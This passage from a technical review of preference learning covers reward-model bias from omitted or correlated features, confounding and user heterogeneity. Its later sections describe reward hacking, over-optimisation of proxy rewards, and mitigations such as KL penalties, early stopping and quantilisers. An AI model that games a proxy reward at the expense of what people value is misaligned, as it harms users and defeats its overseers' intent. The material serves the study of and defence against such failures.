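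Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, ran an experiment of this kind with real text. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of assistant replies scored for truthfulness and instruction following, and defined the reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. They built four training sets of 15,000 comparisons each, which differed in how strongly the two scores were correlated. The reward models received only the text, as activations from an 8-billion-parameter language model, and had to learn the reward from the choices.

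Each model was tested on two sets of reply pairs. The first set had the same correlation as the training data. In every pair in the second set, one reply was more truthful and the other was better at following instructions.

| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, scores in conflict | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

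The conflicting pairs were harder even with no correlation, at least partly because the two differences offset each other and leave a smaller gap in reward, so the important comparison is along each row. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowered the score by 1.7 points on the ordinary test and by 6.7 points on the conflicting pairs. The correlation is 0.63 in the full UltraFeedback dataset, so a developer who used it unchanged would be well within the affected range.

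Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain why results on the ordinary test barely change. If one reply is better on both scores, any positive weights pick it. Good and bad weights can pick different replies only when the two scores conflict. If the score differences are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the share of pairs with a conflict is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50% with no correlation and 14% with a correlation of 0.9. When the correlation is high, bad weights can therefore cause few errors on the test, and the training data contain few pairs that would correct them.

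The text in this experiment contained both features, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the decline as a statistical problem that unlimited data would remove, unlike the bias from a missing feature.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Abbeel and Ng used for driving, infers a reward from behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans point out in a post on the method that a person's values are never observed directly, so training an algorithm only to predict actions doesn't ensure that it gets the values right. Their example is someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will be right on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but a small mistake about how the work leads to the goal could easily push its accuracy below 99%. Selecting for predictive accuracy would then favour the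 model with the worse account of the person's values.

They also give an example in which a mistaken model leads to a confident but wrong conclusion. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work that she cares about, and she puts it off until the last day. After six days, an algorithm that models people as planning rationally, apart from random noise, infers with high confidence that she doesn't care about the work, because it doesn't account for procrastination. A version that allows for people overweighting the present never infers this with confidence from the same behaviour.

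Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to object that, in real life, correctly understanding someone's goals should improve predictions in many small ways, such as predictions of how the person does the boring work. They reply that better accounts of a mechanism don't always predict better, and that simple statistical models of word sequences had long outperformed models built on grammatical structure. Prediction can still be evidence about values, but the test has to include cases where the competing accounts predict different things, which in our example are the long but discreet replies.

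### Causal confusion in robots

Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on something that merely accompanies the cause of people's preferences. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion when it occurs in reward learning. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, by Tien, He and colleagues (2022), describes itself as the first systematic study of the problem in preference learning. Its networks were small by today's standards, but the experiments are still useful because the true reward was known.

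Tien and colleagues used three simulated tasks: reaching a target with a robot arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, they used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements, trained a neural reward model on the labels, and then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward. They also trained a robot on the true reward for comparison.

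| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Robot's success with the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Robot's success with the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the robot trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the successful robot did, so the gap came from a fault in the reward, not from poor training of the robots.

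In nearly all the feeding robot's recorded movements, the spoon approached the mouth from in front, so the signed distance to the mouth (positive in front, negative behind) was almost as good a guide as the absolute distance. The reward model learned the signed version, so the reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In a reaching task, the robot arm folded up and spun because fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the data. When Tien and colleagues removed joint angles, speeds and other irrelevant inputs from this task, performance improved drastically.

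These runs gave the reward model all the information it needed to learn the true reward, so they test whether it selects the wrong features among correlated ones, not what happens when a feature is missing. In a further experiment on feeding, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model. The robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the food was visible to the model and 4.0% of the time when it was hidden. With the food hidden, the robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

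The reward model had shifted its weight roughly as we would expect from the formula for omitted-variable bias. It relied more on one component of the distance between spoon and mouth, which affects the true reward, and also on a joint angle and two components of the robot's action, which don't. This evidence comes from the gradients of a neural network, so it matches the linear formula only in its general pattern.

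A robot trained on the true reward also couldn't see the food, but it succeeded 99.0% of the time. The missing feature therefore wasn't needed to do the task, only to learn the task from comparisons. Good performance by a system with the same inputs doesn't show a developer that φ is complete.

These results complicate the earlier argument for starting with a very long list of features. A long list is less likely to omit a feature that matters, but each irrelevant feature on it could be selected by mistake. Accuracy on unseen pairs doesn't show which problem is worse. In experiments with noisy preferences, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced robots that performed worse than those from models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

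### What has to hold for the weights to carry over

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the problem as one of causal inference. We want to know what a person would choose if we showed them a pair of texts that nobody has judged. They list assumptions that together make recorded choices sufficient to answer this:

- *Consistency.* The recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown that pair.
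- *No confounding.* Nothing unrecorded affects both which texts a person judges and what they prefer.
- *Latent sufficiency.* The texts affect the choice only through some set of underlying features.
- *Latent positivity.* Every combination of those features has some chance of appearing in the data.

A fifth assumption, that every possible text could appear, is unrealistic for language, so latent sufficiency and latent positivity together replace it. Latent sufficiency is another name for completeness. Latent positivity fails when complete replies are never short, or when formal replies only answer questions about work.

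An omitted feature that influences the reward but is unrelated to all the included features causes only shrinkage. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's claim that leaving out any feature that influences the reward will necessarily lead to omitted-variable bias is therefore a little too strong. But they are probably right to expect bias in practice, because properties of text are seldom unrelated.

Their main concern is confounding, because users usually write the prompts themselves. Doctors ask about specialised topics, receive replies full of medical terms, and like those replies. A model that has no information about who is asking will learn that people who receive medical jargon like it, and may then use it with patients.

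To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, mostly on different kinds of prompt. Earlier researchers had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as helpfulness judgements on prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. These labels let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often the type of prompt matched the annotator's goal. They trained each model on 30,000 comparisons, with the annotator's goal as an input.

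A standard model trained on an even mix of cases where the prompt and goal matched and cases where they didn't was right on 60.9% of matching cases and 60.0% of mismatched ones. When prompts and goals always matched in training, as in the original dataset, accuracy was 64.1% on matching cases and 54.9% on mismatched ones. The usual test uses cases like those in training, so the model trained on the confounded data would have scored higher.

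They also tried a model with a separate output for each goal, trained so that its internal features couldn't reveal the annotator's goal. With a 90% match, this raised accuracy on mismatched cases from 55.9% to 58.9%. With a 100% match, it didn't help, and accuracy was 53.5%. Better training can help a model learn more from a few informative cases, but it can't make up for having none. These models were also given each annotator's goal, which a developer usually doesn't know. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people for their reasons, as in ReCouPLe.

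### Differences between people as an omitted variable

Suppose now that users see pairs at random, so that confounding isn't an issue. A single fitted weight vector still leaves out who is choosing. If user i has weights wᵢ and the average over users is w̄, the lead of one option over another for that user is

wᵢ·Δφ = w̄·Δφ + (wᵢ − w̄)·Δφ.

A model with one weight vector omits the last term. For any given pair, that term averages to zero across users, so it has no slope on the included features and doesn't cause the kind of omitted-variable bias we started with. But its variance is larger for pairs on which users disagree more, so the weights shrink more in some directions than in others. This can change their relative sizes as well as their overall scale.

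Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, work out what the fit recovers instead of w̄. If the feature differences are normally distributed, the fitted weights are proportional to an average of the users' weights in which each user counts in proportion to

average over pairs of p(1 − p),

where p is the probability that this user picks the first option. For someone who chooses at random, p(1 − p) is 0.25. For someone who is 95% sure, it is about 0.05. So the standard fit counts undecided users most and nearly ignores those with firm preferences.

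One of their examples produces a false selection even though the features are uncorrelated. Suppose half the users put a weight of 2 on a reply's accuracy and −1 on its length, and the other half put 0 and 1. The average weights are 1 and 0, so length shouldn't count overall. If the differences in accuracy and length between two replies are independent and each has a variance of 1, the second group's choices are less predictable, so its users count about 1.5 times as much in the fit as those in the first. The fitted model gives length a positive weight, about 23% as large as the weight on accuracy.

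Suppose, in another example, that users choose between only two replies. 70% slightly prefer the one that names the colleague, with a lead of 1, and the other 30% strongly prefer the other reply, with a lead of 10. The average lead for naming the colleague is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, so that reply does more harm than good. But 73% of the first group choose it, which is 51% of all users, so the fitted model ranks it first and would still do so if the second group's lead were 1,000.

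Whether this is a mistake depends on what the developer wants to measure. Aouad and colleagues take average utility as the goal and cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to justify it. Someone who thinks each person should have one vote might be happy with the 51%. It is also hard to infer strength of feeling from weights that reflect consistency, since a person can be perfectly consistent about something that hardly matters to them. Even so, a developer who reads the fitted weights as the average of what users care about will be wrong.

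Their remedy, the sign estimator, changes only the measure of fit. Instead of maximising the log probability of the recorded choices, it looks for the weights that agree with as many of them as possible:

maximise the sum of c·sign(w·Δφ),

where c is 1 if the person chose the first option and −1 if they chose the second. Suppose users' values are distributed symmetrically around the average. Then most choices in any pair favour the option with the higher average value, and with enough data the estimator recovers the direction of w̄. In the example with accuracy and length, it gives length the correct weight of zero.

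The sign estimator depends on the symmetry assumption, which fails in the example with the objectors, where a mild majority faces an intense minority. Since 51% of choices favour the reply that names the colleague, the estimator also ranks that reply first, so it doesn't solve the problem that Aouad and colleagues use to motivate it. It also learns more slowly. Its error bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3) in the number of comparisons n, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data. Finding the exact optimum is intractable in general, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation.

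Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. Each was a language model prompted with a real person's survey answers, which gave its probability of preferring one reply to another in 43,834 pairs. They fitted a weight vector to each simulated person, using 2,880 features from the last layer of another language model, and treated the average of these vectors as the truth. The standard fit was 63° away from this average and the sign estimator was 41° away, even though the simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption. The standard fit disagreed with the average on 12% of pairs, compared with 8% for the sign estimator. When the differences between people were exaggerated, the standard fit got worse faster than the sign estimator did.

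This is encouraging, but real people may differ in ways that a language model playing them doesn't reproduce. The true values were also defined with the same features the estimators used, so φ was missing only the person's identity. These results also show that agreement on choices is weak evidence that the weights are accurate. Weights 63° from the truth still picked the right reply in 88% of pairs, because replies differ mostly along a few directions of the feature space. If they differed equally in every direction, an error that large would lead to disagreement on 35% of pairs.

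## What happens when the projected objective is optimised

The last step of preference learning searches for whatever scores highest, which may be unlike anything in the data. For example, the model that leaves out privacy, with fitted weights of 1.69 for accuracy and −0.42 for length, scores a completely inaccurate 50-word reply above a fully accurate 500-word one. Annotators may never have seen such a pair, but a search for high scores leads to very short replies.

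### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model what a search of this kind does to the features that its objective leaves out. Their model has four parts:

- A state of the world is a list of L features, and people want more of each one. Every feature has a lower bound.
- A cost function c, which rises with every feature, limits what is possible. Only states with c ≤ 0 are affordable.
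- The true value v also rises with every feature.
- The proxy objective rises with some of the features and ignores the rest.

A projected objective w·Pφ(X) fits this description if P keeps some of the named features and drops others. (We can flip the sign of any feature people dislike.) The model's only assumption about the optimiser's route is that it eventually reaches the highest proxy score its resources allow.

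Their first theorem is that if the process settles on a state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the process has settled on a state where some omitted feature is still above its lower bound.
2. Lower that feature slightly. The cost falls and the proxy score stays the same.
3. Spend the saving on a feature that the proxy includes. The proxy score rises.
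4. The state therefore didn't have the highest affordable score, so the process can't have settled there.

These steps do not use the true value v, so how much people care about an omitted feature does not affect how readily the optimiser gives it up.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The true value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the designers optimise only revenue and engagement quality, because these are the easiest to measure, and the system starts with 3 of each and 6 of the other two, a total of 18. It ends with about 7.1 of each included feature and none of the others, a total of 14.1. (Squaring makes negative values costly too, so the optimiser stops at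 zero however low the bounds are. The example shows a loss, but not an unlimited one.)

### When the loss has no limit

Having every omitted feature at its minimum isn't necessarily bad, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Their condition is that, for every level of value u, the set of states that are within the resource limit and worth at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. This set ignores the lower bounds on features. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or is worth less than u.

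They prove that the condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, every omitted feature and every u, optimisation eventually brings the true value down to u or below, provided that the feature's lower bound is low enough. Diminishing returns are one way to satisfy the condition. It holds if value and cost are both sums of per-feature terms, the value gained per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as a feature grows, and the marginal cost of each feature never falls below some positive amount.

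The condition fails for any weighted sum of features if each feature uses a fixed amount of the budget per unit. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which the true value is x + 2y, the budget is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y. Each unit of budget moved from x to y raises the true value by 1, so the incomplete proxy is safe. If the proxy were x, each unit moved from y to x would lower the true value by 1, and the total loss would depend only on how far y could fall.

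If preferences are linear and prices are fixed, a projection is safe to optimise as long as it keeps the feature that gives the most value per unit of cost and correctly weights the features it keeps. But these assumptions are hard to believe, because they imply that in the best possible state the entire budget goes to a single feature and everything else is at its minimum.

### An example with two features

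Neth's main example has two features, x and y, such as happiness and beauty. The true value is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can fall below zero, and the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each feature and a true value of about 6.64.

Suppose we start at (3, 3), and the optimiser lowers y only when it has to:

| x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
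| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Raising x helps at first, while there is budget to spare. Once the budget is used up, each further increase in x lowers y by more than the last. Raising x from 4 to 4.25 lowers y from 2 to 0.

The optimiser ends at the same point when it starts from (2, 2), but the true value at (2, 2) was only 4, so optimisation raises the true value slightly. The main difference is the amount of unused budget, since (3, 3) uses 16 of the available 20 and (2, 2) uses only 8.

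### Two objections and two replacements

Neth's first objection is that the compactness condition is too weak to explain when proxies fail. The example satisfies the condition, yet optimisation from (2, 2) does no harm. The theorem guarantees harm only if the lower bound is low enough. If y could fall to −10, the optimiser would raise x from 4.25 to 4.32 and lower the true value to −5.68.

Neth also objects that the condition is too strong, because it excludes every value function with a floor. If no state can be worth less than some amount, the set of feasible states worth at least that amount includes every feasible state. This set is unbounded when we ignore the lower bounds, so it isn't compact. But if the true value is σ(x + y), which always lies between 0 and 1, states are ranked exactly as they are by x + y, and the optimiser still goes from (3, 3) to the same inferior corner.

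The second objection leaves the theorem itself intact. A value function with a floor can't produce an unlimited loss, so any condition for unlimited loss has to exclude it. The objection does show that we need a different condition if we want to know when optimisation makes things worse at all. Neth proposes two:

- *Minimal Balance.* In every affordable state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
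- *Actual Balance.* At least one omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and every affordable state where that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start.

Combined with the first theorem, Minimal Balance implies that the state with the highest proxy score is never the best one. It may still be better than the starting point, as it is when we start from (2, 2). Neth calls its shortfall in value from the best state the ideal proxy loss, which is about 2.4 in the example. Finding and optimising the true value would be worthwhile if doing so gave up less value than that.

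If Actual Balance holds, the true value eventually falls below its starting level. The condition holds at (3, 3), because no feasible state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, and the true value ends 1.75 below its starting level. It fails at (2, 2), where the true value ends 0.25 above its starting level.

Both conditions also require weaker assumptions about true value. Actual Balance requires only that some states are better than others, and Minimal Balance requires only a set of best states.

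However, Actual Balance comes close to assuming the theorem's conclusion. The theorem shows that omitted features end at their minimum, and Actual Balance is the assumption that any such outcome is worse than the start. The argument therefore depends on whether real situations satisfy Actual Balance. Neth argues that they do because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. An academic department that maximises its number of publications may gain by accepting slightly less significant papers, but no number of worthless papers would make up for losing significance altogether. This seems right for a department that already does good research, but less convincing for a situation that is bad in every respect and has resources to spare.

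Neither condition tells us what happens in the short run. In the table above, the true value rose before it fell, but only because we assumed an optimiser that lowers y gradually. One that cut y to zero immediately and raised x only slightly would also satisfy the theorem. Neth acknowledges that the results concern the long run, and that predicting when the harm starts would require stronger assumptions about the optimiser's path.

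### Which assumptions do the damage

Changing one assumption at a time in Neth's example shows how much the outcome depends on each. Every row starts at (3, 3), where the true value is 6.

| Change | Final state | True value |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |
| y can't fall below 2.5 | (3.84, 2.5) | 6.34 |
| y is always at least half of x | (4, 2) | 6 |
| y uses none of the budget | (4.32, 3) | 7.32 |

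Optimisation can produce a gain instead of a loss if the omitted feature cannot fall too far. Here it breaks even when the lower bound on y is 2 and produces a gain when the bound is higher. In our reply example, privacy runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 1, so giving it up can lower a reply's value by at most 1. In general, if an objective has the correct weights on the features it keeps, the loss from optimising it is at most each omitted feature's weight times the distance that feature can fall, summed over the omitted features. The safety of a medical dose, for example, can fall much further than privacy can.

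If y uses none of the budget, the optimiser gains nothing by lowering y. Politeness may be like this for an assistant, since a polite answer can be just as accurate as a rude one. Privacy is probably different, because details about the colleague often make an answer more specific. The last row also assumes that nothing else changes y. The proxy does not depend on y, so optimising it does not prevent side effects on y.

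When y is always at least half of x, lowering y eventually stops freeing up budget for x, and the optimiser has to maintain some y to get more x. This protection depends on a constraint that holds in every state the optimiser can reach. A correlation in the training data gives much weaker protection. Neth notes that two features can be correlated among the options we have seen but stop being correlated under optimisation. The first theorem explains why, since the optimiser gains by finding states where the correlation fails.

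### Proxies that correlate with the truth

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in these terms. A proxy reward counts as reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy.

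In a traffic simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, the true aim is short commutes and the proxy is average vehicle speed. The two are correlated when cars drive as people normally do. Once reinforcement learning optimised the proxy, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below that of the base policy. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in RLHF. Their definition of reward hacking lets the proxy be wrong by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely produces, which is realistic for a reward model with a missing feature.

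A correlation below 1 between the score and the true value isn't enough to make hard optimisation harmful. If the two are jointly normal with a positive correlation r, options that score t standard deviations above average are, on average, r·t standard deviations above average in true value, however large t is. A harder search then raises the true value by less than the score, in standard deviations, but still raises it on average. For the true value to fall, the relationship has to be worse among the highest-scoring options than among typical ones.

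Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small example where this happens. The reward is αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the probability that a reply is acceptable and s is a spurious feature that people happened to reward in the data. (The weight that length picks up when φ lacks privacy is spurious in this sense.) With α = 0.6, three replies look like this:

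| Reply | Share before training | Acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward has a correlation of 0.88 with acceptability before training, which looks excellent, but the highest reward goes to the worst reply. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from the original model. The best policy then multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales, so a smaller λ means harder optimisation. Gans shows that average acceptability approaches 0.4 as λ goes to zero, compared with 0.743 before training. The values in between are also instructive:

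| λ | Share of reply 3 | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.555 |
| Limit at 0 | 100% | 0.4 |

Training first moves probability from reply 2 to reply 1, which is an improvement, and later moves it from reply 1 to reply 3. When λ is below about 0.008, the trained model is worse than the untrained one. The average reward rises throughout, so monitoring it would not reveal the decline.

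### Over-optimisation in reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained proxy reward models on its judgements, and optimised against the proxies. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence K, which is the average, over the new policy's replies, of the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's probability under the new policy and its probability under the original. Picking the best of 16 replies, for example, gives a K of at most about 1.8. The gold score at first rose roughly as √K, then declined.

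*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises experiments by Gao and colleagues in which larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores. Policy size mattered little, although they tested only two sizes. The review also cites a later study of methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. In other work it cites, more capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward but a lower true one. Greater capability may therefore help or hurt, perhaps depending on whether it is used to judge options or to search for them.

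The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on updated human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time. It also warns that improving the reasoning of the model that evaluates replies doesn't necessarily make the system more robust.

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence limit of K, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

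√min(log M, K).

They derive it from a simple model in which each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. Two ceilings apply:

- A policy that stays within K of a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K).
- M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them relevant, and the data contain no information about the rest. The best of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)) above average.

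The lower of the two ceilings limits the gain. If p is 0.01, going from 10,000 comparisons to 10 million raises the second ceiling from about 3.3σ to 4.9σ, so a thousand times as much data raises it by about half. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

The test of the law used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It used 600 sampled replies to each of 1,000 prompts and up to 300,000 comparisons from the gold model. The law explained 97–99% of the variation in performance and fitted both best-of-n sampling and a policy that shifts probability towards high-scoring replies.

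This is strong evidence about the effects of limited data but weaker evidence about omitted features, because the gold reward model defines what counts as good. If that model doesn't detect something people care about, such as a subtle breach of privacy, the experiment can't measure the loss. Gao and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation, so the true value could start to fall before the gold score does.

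### Stopping early or changing the objective

If optimisation helps at first and harms later, we could stop when it starts to do harm. In Neth's example, stopping at (3.58, 3) would give a value of 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. Neth considers such a strategy: optimise the best available proxy, stop if the true value starts to fall, then look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether the true value is going up or down, without having to measure it.

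Even a decline can be hard to recognise. The harm may appear only after a delay, or something unrelated to the optimiser may cause the decline. Evaluators may also be unable to see the omitted feature. In Lang and Forré's example, an evaluator who misses a vulnerability in a block of code would think the code was getting better as vulnerabilities accumulated. Stopping also requires a system that lets people switch it off, which Neth doesn't take for granted.

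Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that stopping the optimiser guarantees nothing by itself in the worst case. The optimiser might destroy a great deal of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in an included one, so the only safe choice would be not to start it. They get better results by assuming that the optimiser is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted feature only as much as it must to increase an included one. People can then steer it by changing the objective at regular intervals.

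The right objective depends on each feature's sensitivity, which is the value gained per unit of cost. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, a little extra budget adds four times as much value when spent on y as on x, so the proxy should switch to y. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimising the most sensitive features increases the true value near the current state. If the optimiser can also hold every omitted feature constant, repeatedly trading the least sensitive feature for the most sensitive one leads to the best state.

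Neth replies that someone would have to measure every feature and how strongly the true value responds to it. People use proxies because they can't do this. The method also requires the compactness condition, smoothness and diminishing returns.

### Staying close to a reference policy

The penalty in Gans's example limits the optimiser in a different way, by discouraging it from departing from a reference policy, usually the language model before RLHF. This can protect features that nobody has listed. For example, a model that learned from human writing may treat other people's private details with some discretion, and a model that stays close to it will keep most of that discretion even if the reward doesn't include privacy.

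Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in the true reward, and a short calculation shows why. Express both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. Then

proxy = r·true + √(1 − r²)·e,

where e is an error with a variance of 1 that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. Optimisation can raise the average of e, but by no more than √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the base policy. (It is the base policy's average of (ratio − 1)², where the ratio is how many times as likely the new policy makes an outcome.) Therefore

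gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r.

With r = 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of 0.63 if χ² is 1, 0.14 if χ² is 4, and no true gain if χ² is 6.

Current RLHF systems penalise KL divergence, which responds much less than χ² to rare events. If training makes a disaster happen once in 100 replies instead of once in 10,000, this adds about 0.98 to χ² but only 0.04 to the KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising χ², applied to how often the system reaches each combination of situation and action. Comparing only the actions chosen in each situation can miss small changes that add up to a very different outcome, like a slight but constant pull on a steering wheel. In their experiments, penalising situations and actions together gave better true performance than penalising actions alone in every environment.

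A developer has to know r, or something equivalent, to set the penalty. Because r describes ordinary behaviour under the base policy, the developer can estimate it roughly from held-out comparisons, but only if the people making the comparisons can see every feature that matters to them. Aouad and colleagues propose a rule that uses the number of comparisons instead, which makes sense when the error comes from limited data. If a feature is missing, the fitted weights settle on the wrong values, and the rule would keep allowing more optimisation as the data grew even though the proxy had stopped improving.

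A penalty also treats good and bad departures alike. If the reference policy is careless about privacy, staying close to it preserves the carelessness.

### Quantilisers

A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, doesn't choose the highest-scoring option. It ranks the options from a base distribution by their score and picks at random from the top fraction f, such as the top 10%. No option can then become more than 1/f times as likely as it was, so for any kind of harm,

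expected harm ≤ (expected harm under the base distribution) / f.

If one reply in 1,000 leaks private details under the base distribution, sampling from the top-scoring 10% produces at most one leak in 100, however highly leaks score. Similarly, best-of-n sampling makes any reply at most n times as likely, so with n = 16, at most 1.6% of replies would leak.

This guarantee covers features that nobody has thought of, so it is attractive when φ may be incomplete. But choosing f requires knowing how much harm the base distribution does, including harm from those unknown features, and how much harm is acceptable. With Gans's three replies, sampling from the top 50% gives an average acceptability of 0.88, better than any setting of the penalty. The top 10% gives 0.80, and the top 5% gives 0.70, which is worse than no optimisation. Bad replies with high rewards make up 2% of the base distribution,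 and someone who didn't know that couldn't tell which of these fractions was safe.

A developer could instead set f from the proxy's measured error. If the score is off by k on average under the base distribution, it is off by at most k/f on average among the selected options, so the average true value of those options is at least their average score minus k/f. Measuring k is difficult for the same reason as measuring r, because the people who supply the true values have to notice the omitted feature.

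The guarantee also weakens quickly when a system takes many steps. Choosing from the top 10% of actions at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence 10 billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. To keep the original bound, the quantiliser has to rank and sample complete plans, and a useful plan may almost never come up in that distribution.

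## How much of human preference the learned features of language models capture

How much harm a search for high scores can do depends on how much of what people care about is missing from φ. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring this for language models by testing how well a few dozen learned features predict the choices in seven widely used preference datasets.

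### Learning features from pairs of replies

Their method applies a sparse autoencoder to the difference between two replies:

1. Turn each reply into a vector of 1,536 numbers with an OpenAI text-embedding model, and subtract one reply's vector from the other's.
2. Train an autoencoder with 32 features on these differences, without any information about which reply won. On average, four features are active for a pair, and the sign of each shows which reply has more of the property.
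3. Show a language model five pairs on which a feature is strong, and ask it to describe how the replies differ.
4. Have a second language model apply that description to 300 other pairs. Keep the feature only if these labels correlate significantly with its activations.
5. Fit a logistic regression of people's choices on each remaining feature, holding the difference in length fixed.

On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed step 4. When Movva and colleagues used 32 principal components instead, only about five passed, so the autoencoder's features were much easier to describe.

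The first four steps don't use anyone's choices, but they show which preferences a dataset can measure, because choosing between two replies reveals nothing about a property on which the replies always match. People in two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, got the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. The replies in PRISM come from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four replies with diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. The same person's choices would therefore reveal different parts of their preferences in each dataset.

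The other datasets are LMArena, a site where users vote between replies from two models; HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements; Reddit comments ranked by votes; PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety; and the mixture used to train the Tulu 3 models.

### What a share of 67% measures

Movva and colleagues measure prediction by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The sparse features reach an average of 0.672. A reward model that they fine-tuned from a language model with 3 billion parameters reaches 0.766. They then compute

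share = (AUC of the features − 0.5) / (AUC of the reward model − 0.5),

and report an average of 67%. (The two average AUCs give 65%, so the 67% is presumably the average of the seven separate shares.)

The share varies widely around the average. In an earlier version of the paper, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) gave shares of 93% for LMArena, 77% for PRISM and 30% for HH-RLHF. They also reported that a linear classifier on all 1,536 embedding numbers reaches 77% on average, so roughly two thirds of the shortfall arises before the autoencoder is applied.

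It would be a mistake to read 67% as the proportion of human preference that the features contain. The denominator is another model's success at predicting recorded choices, so a feature can be missing without lowering the share:

- *Both models lack it.* If neither model can detect a breach of privacy, both predict worse than they could, and the share may not change. Suppose a reward model that could detect privacy would score 0.80 instead of 0.766. The share computed from the averages would then be 57% instead of 65%, with exactly the same features.
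- *The replies in each pair match on it.* Privacy can't affect a choice between two equally discreet replies.
- *Annotators don't notice it.* If evaluators miss a vulnerability in a block of code, a model that ignores vulnerabilities predicts their choices perfectly.

Rare properties barely affect the share either. If one pair in 1,000 differs in privacy, a model that guesses on those pairs is only 0.05 percentage points less accurate than one that gets them all right.

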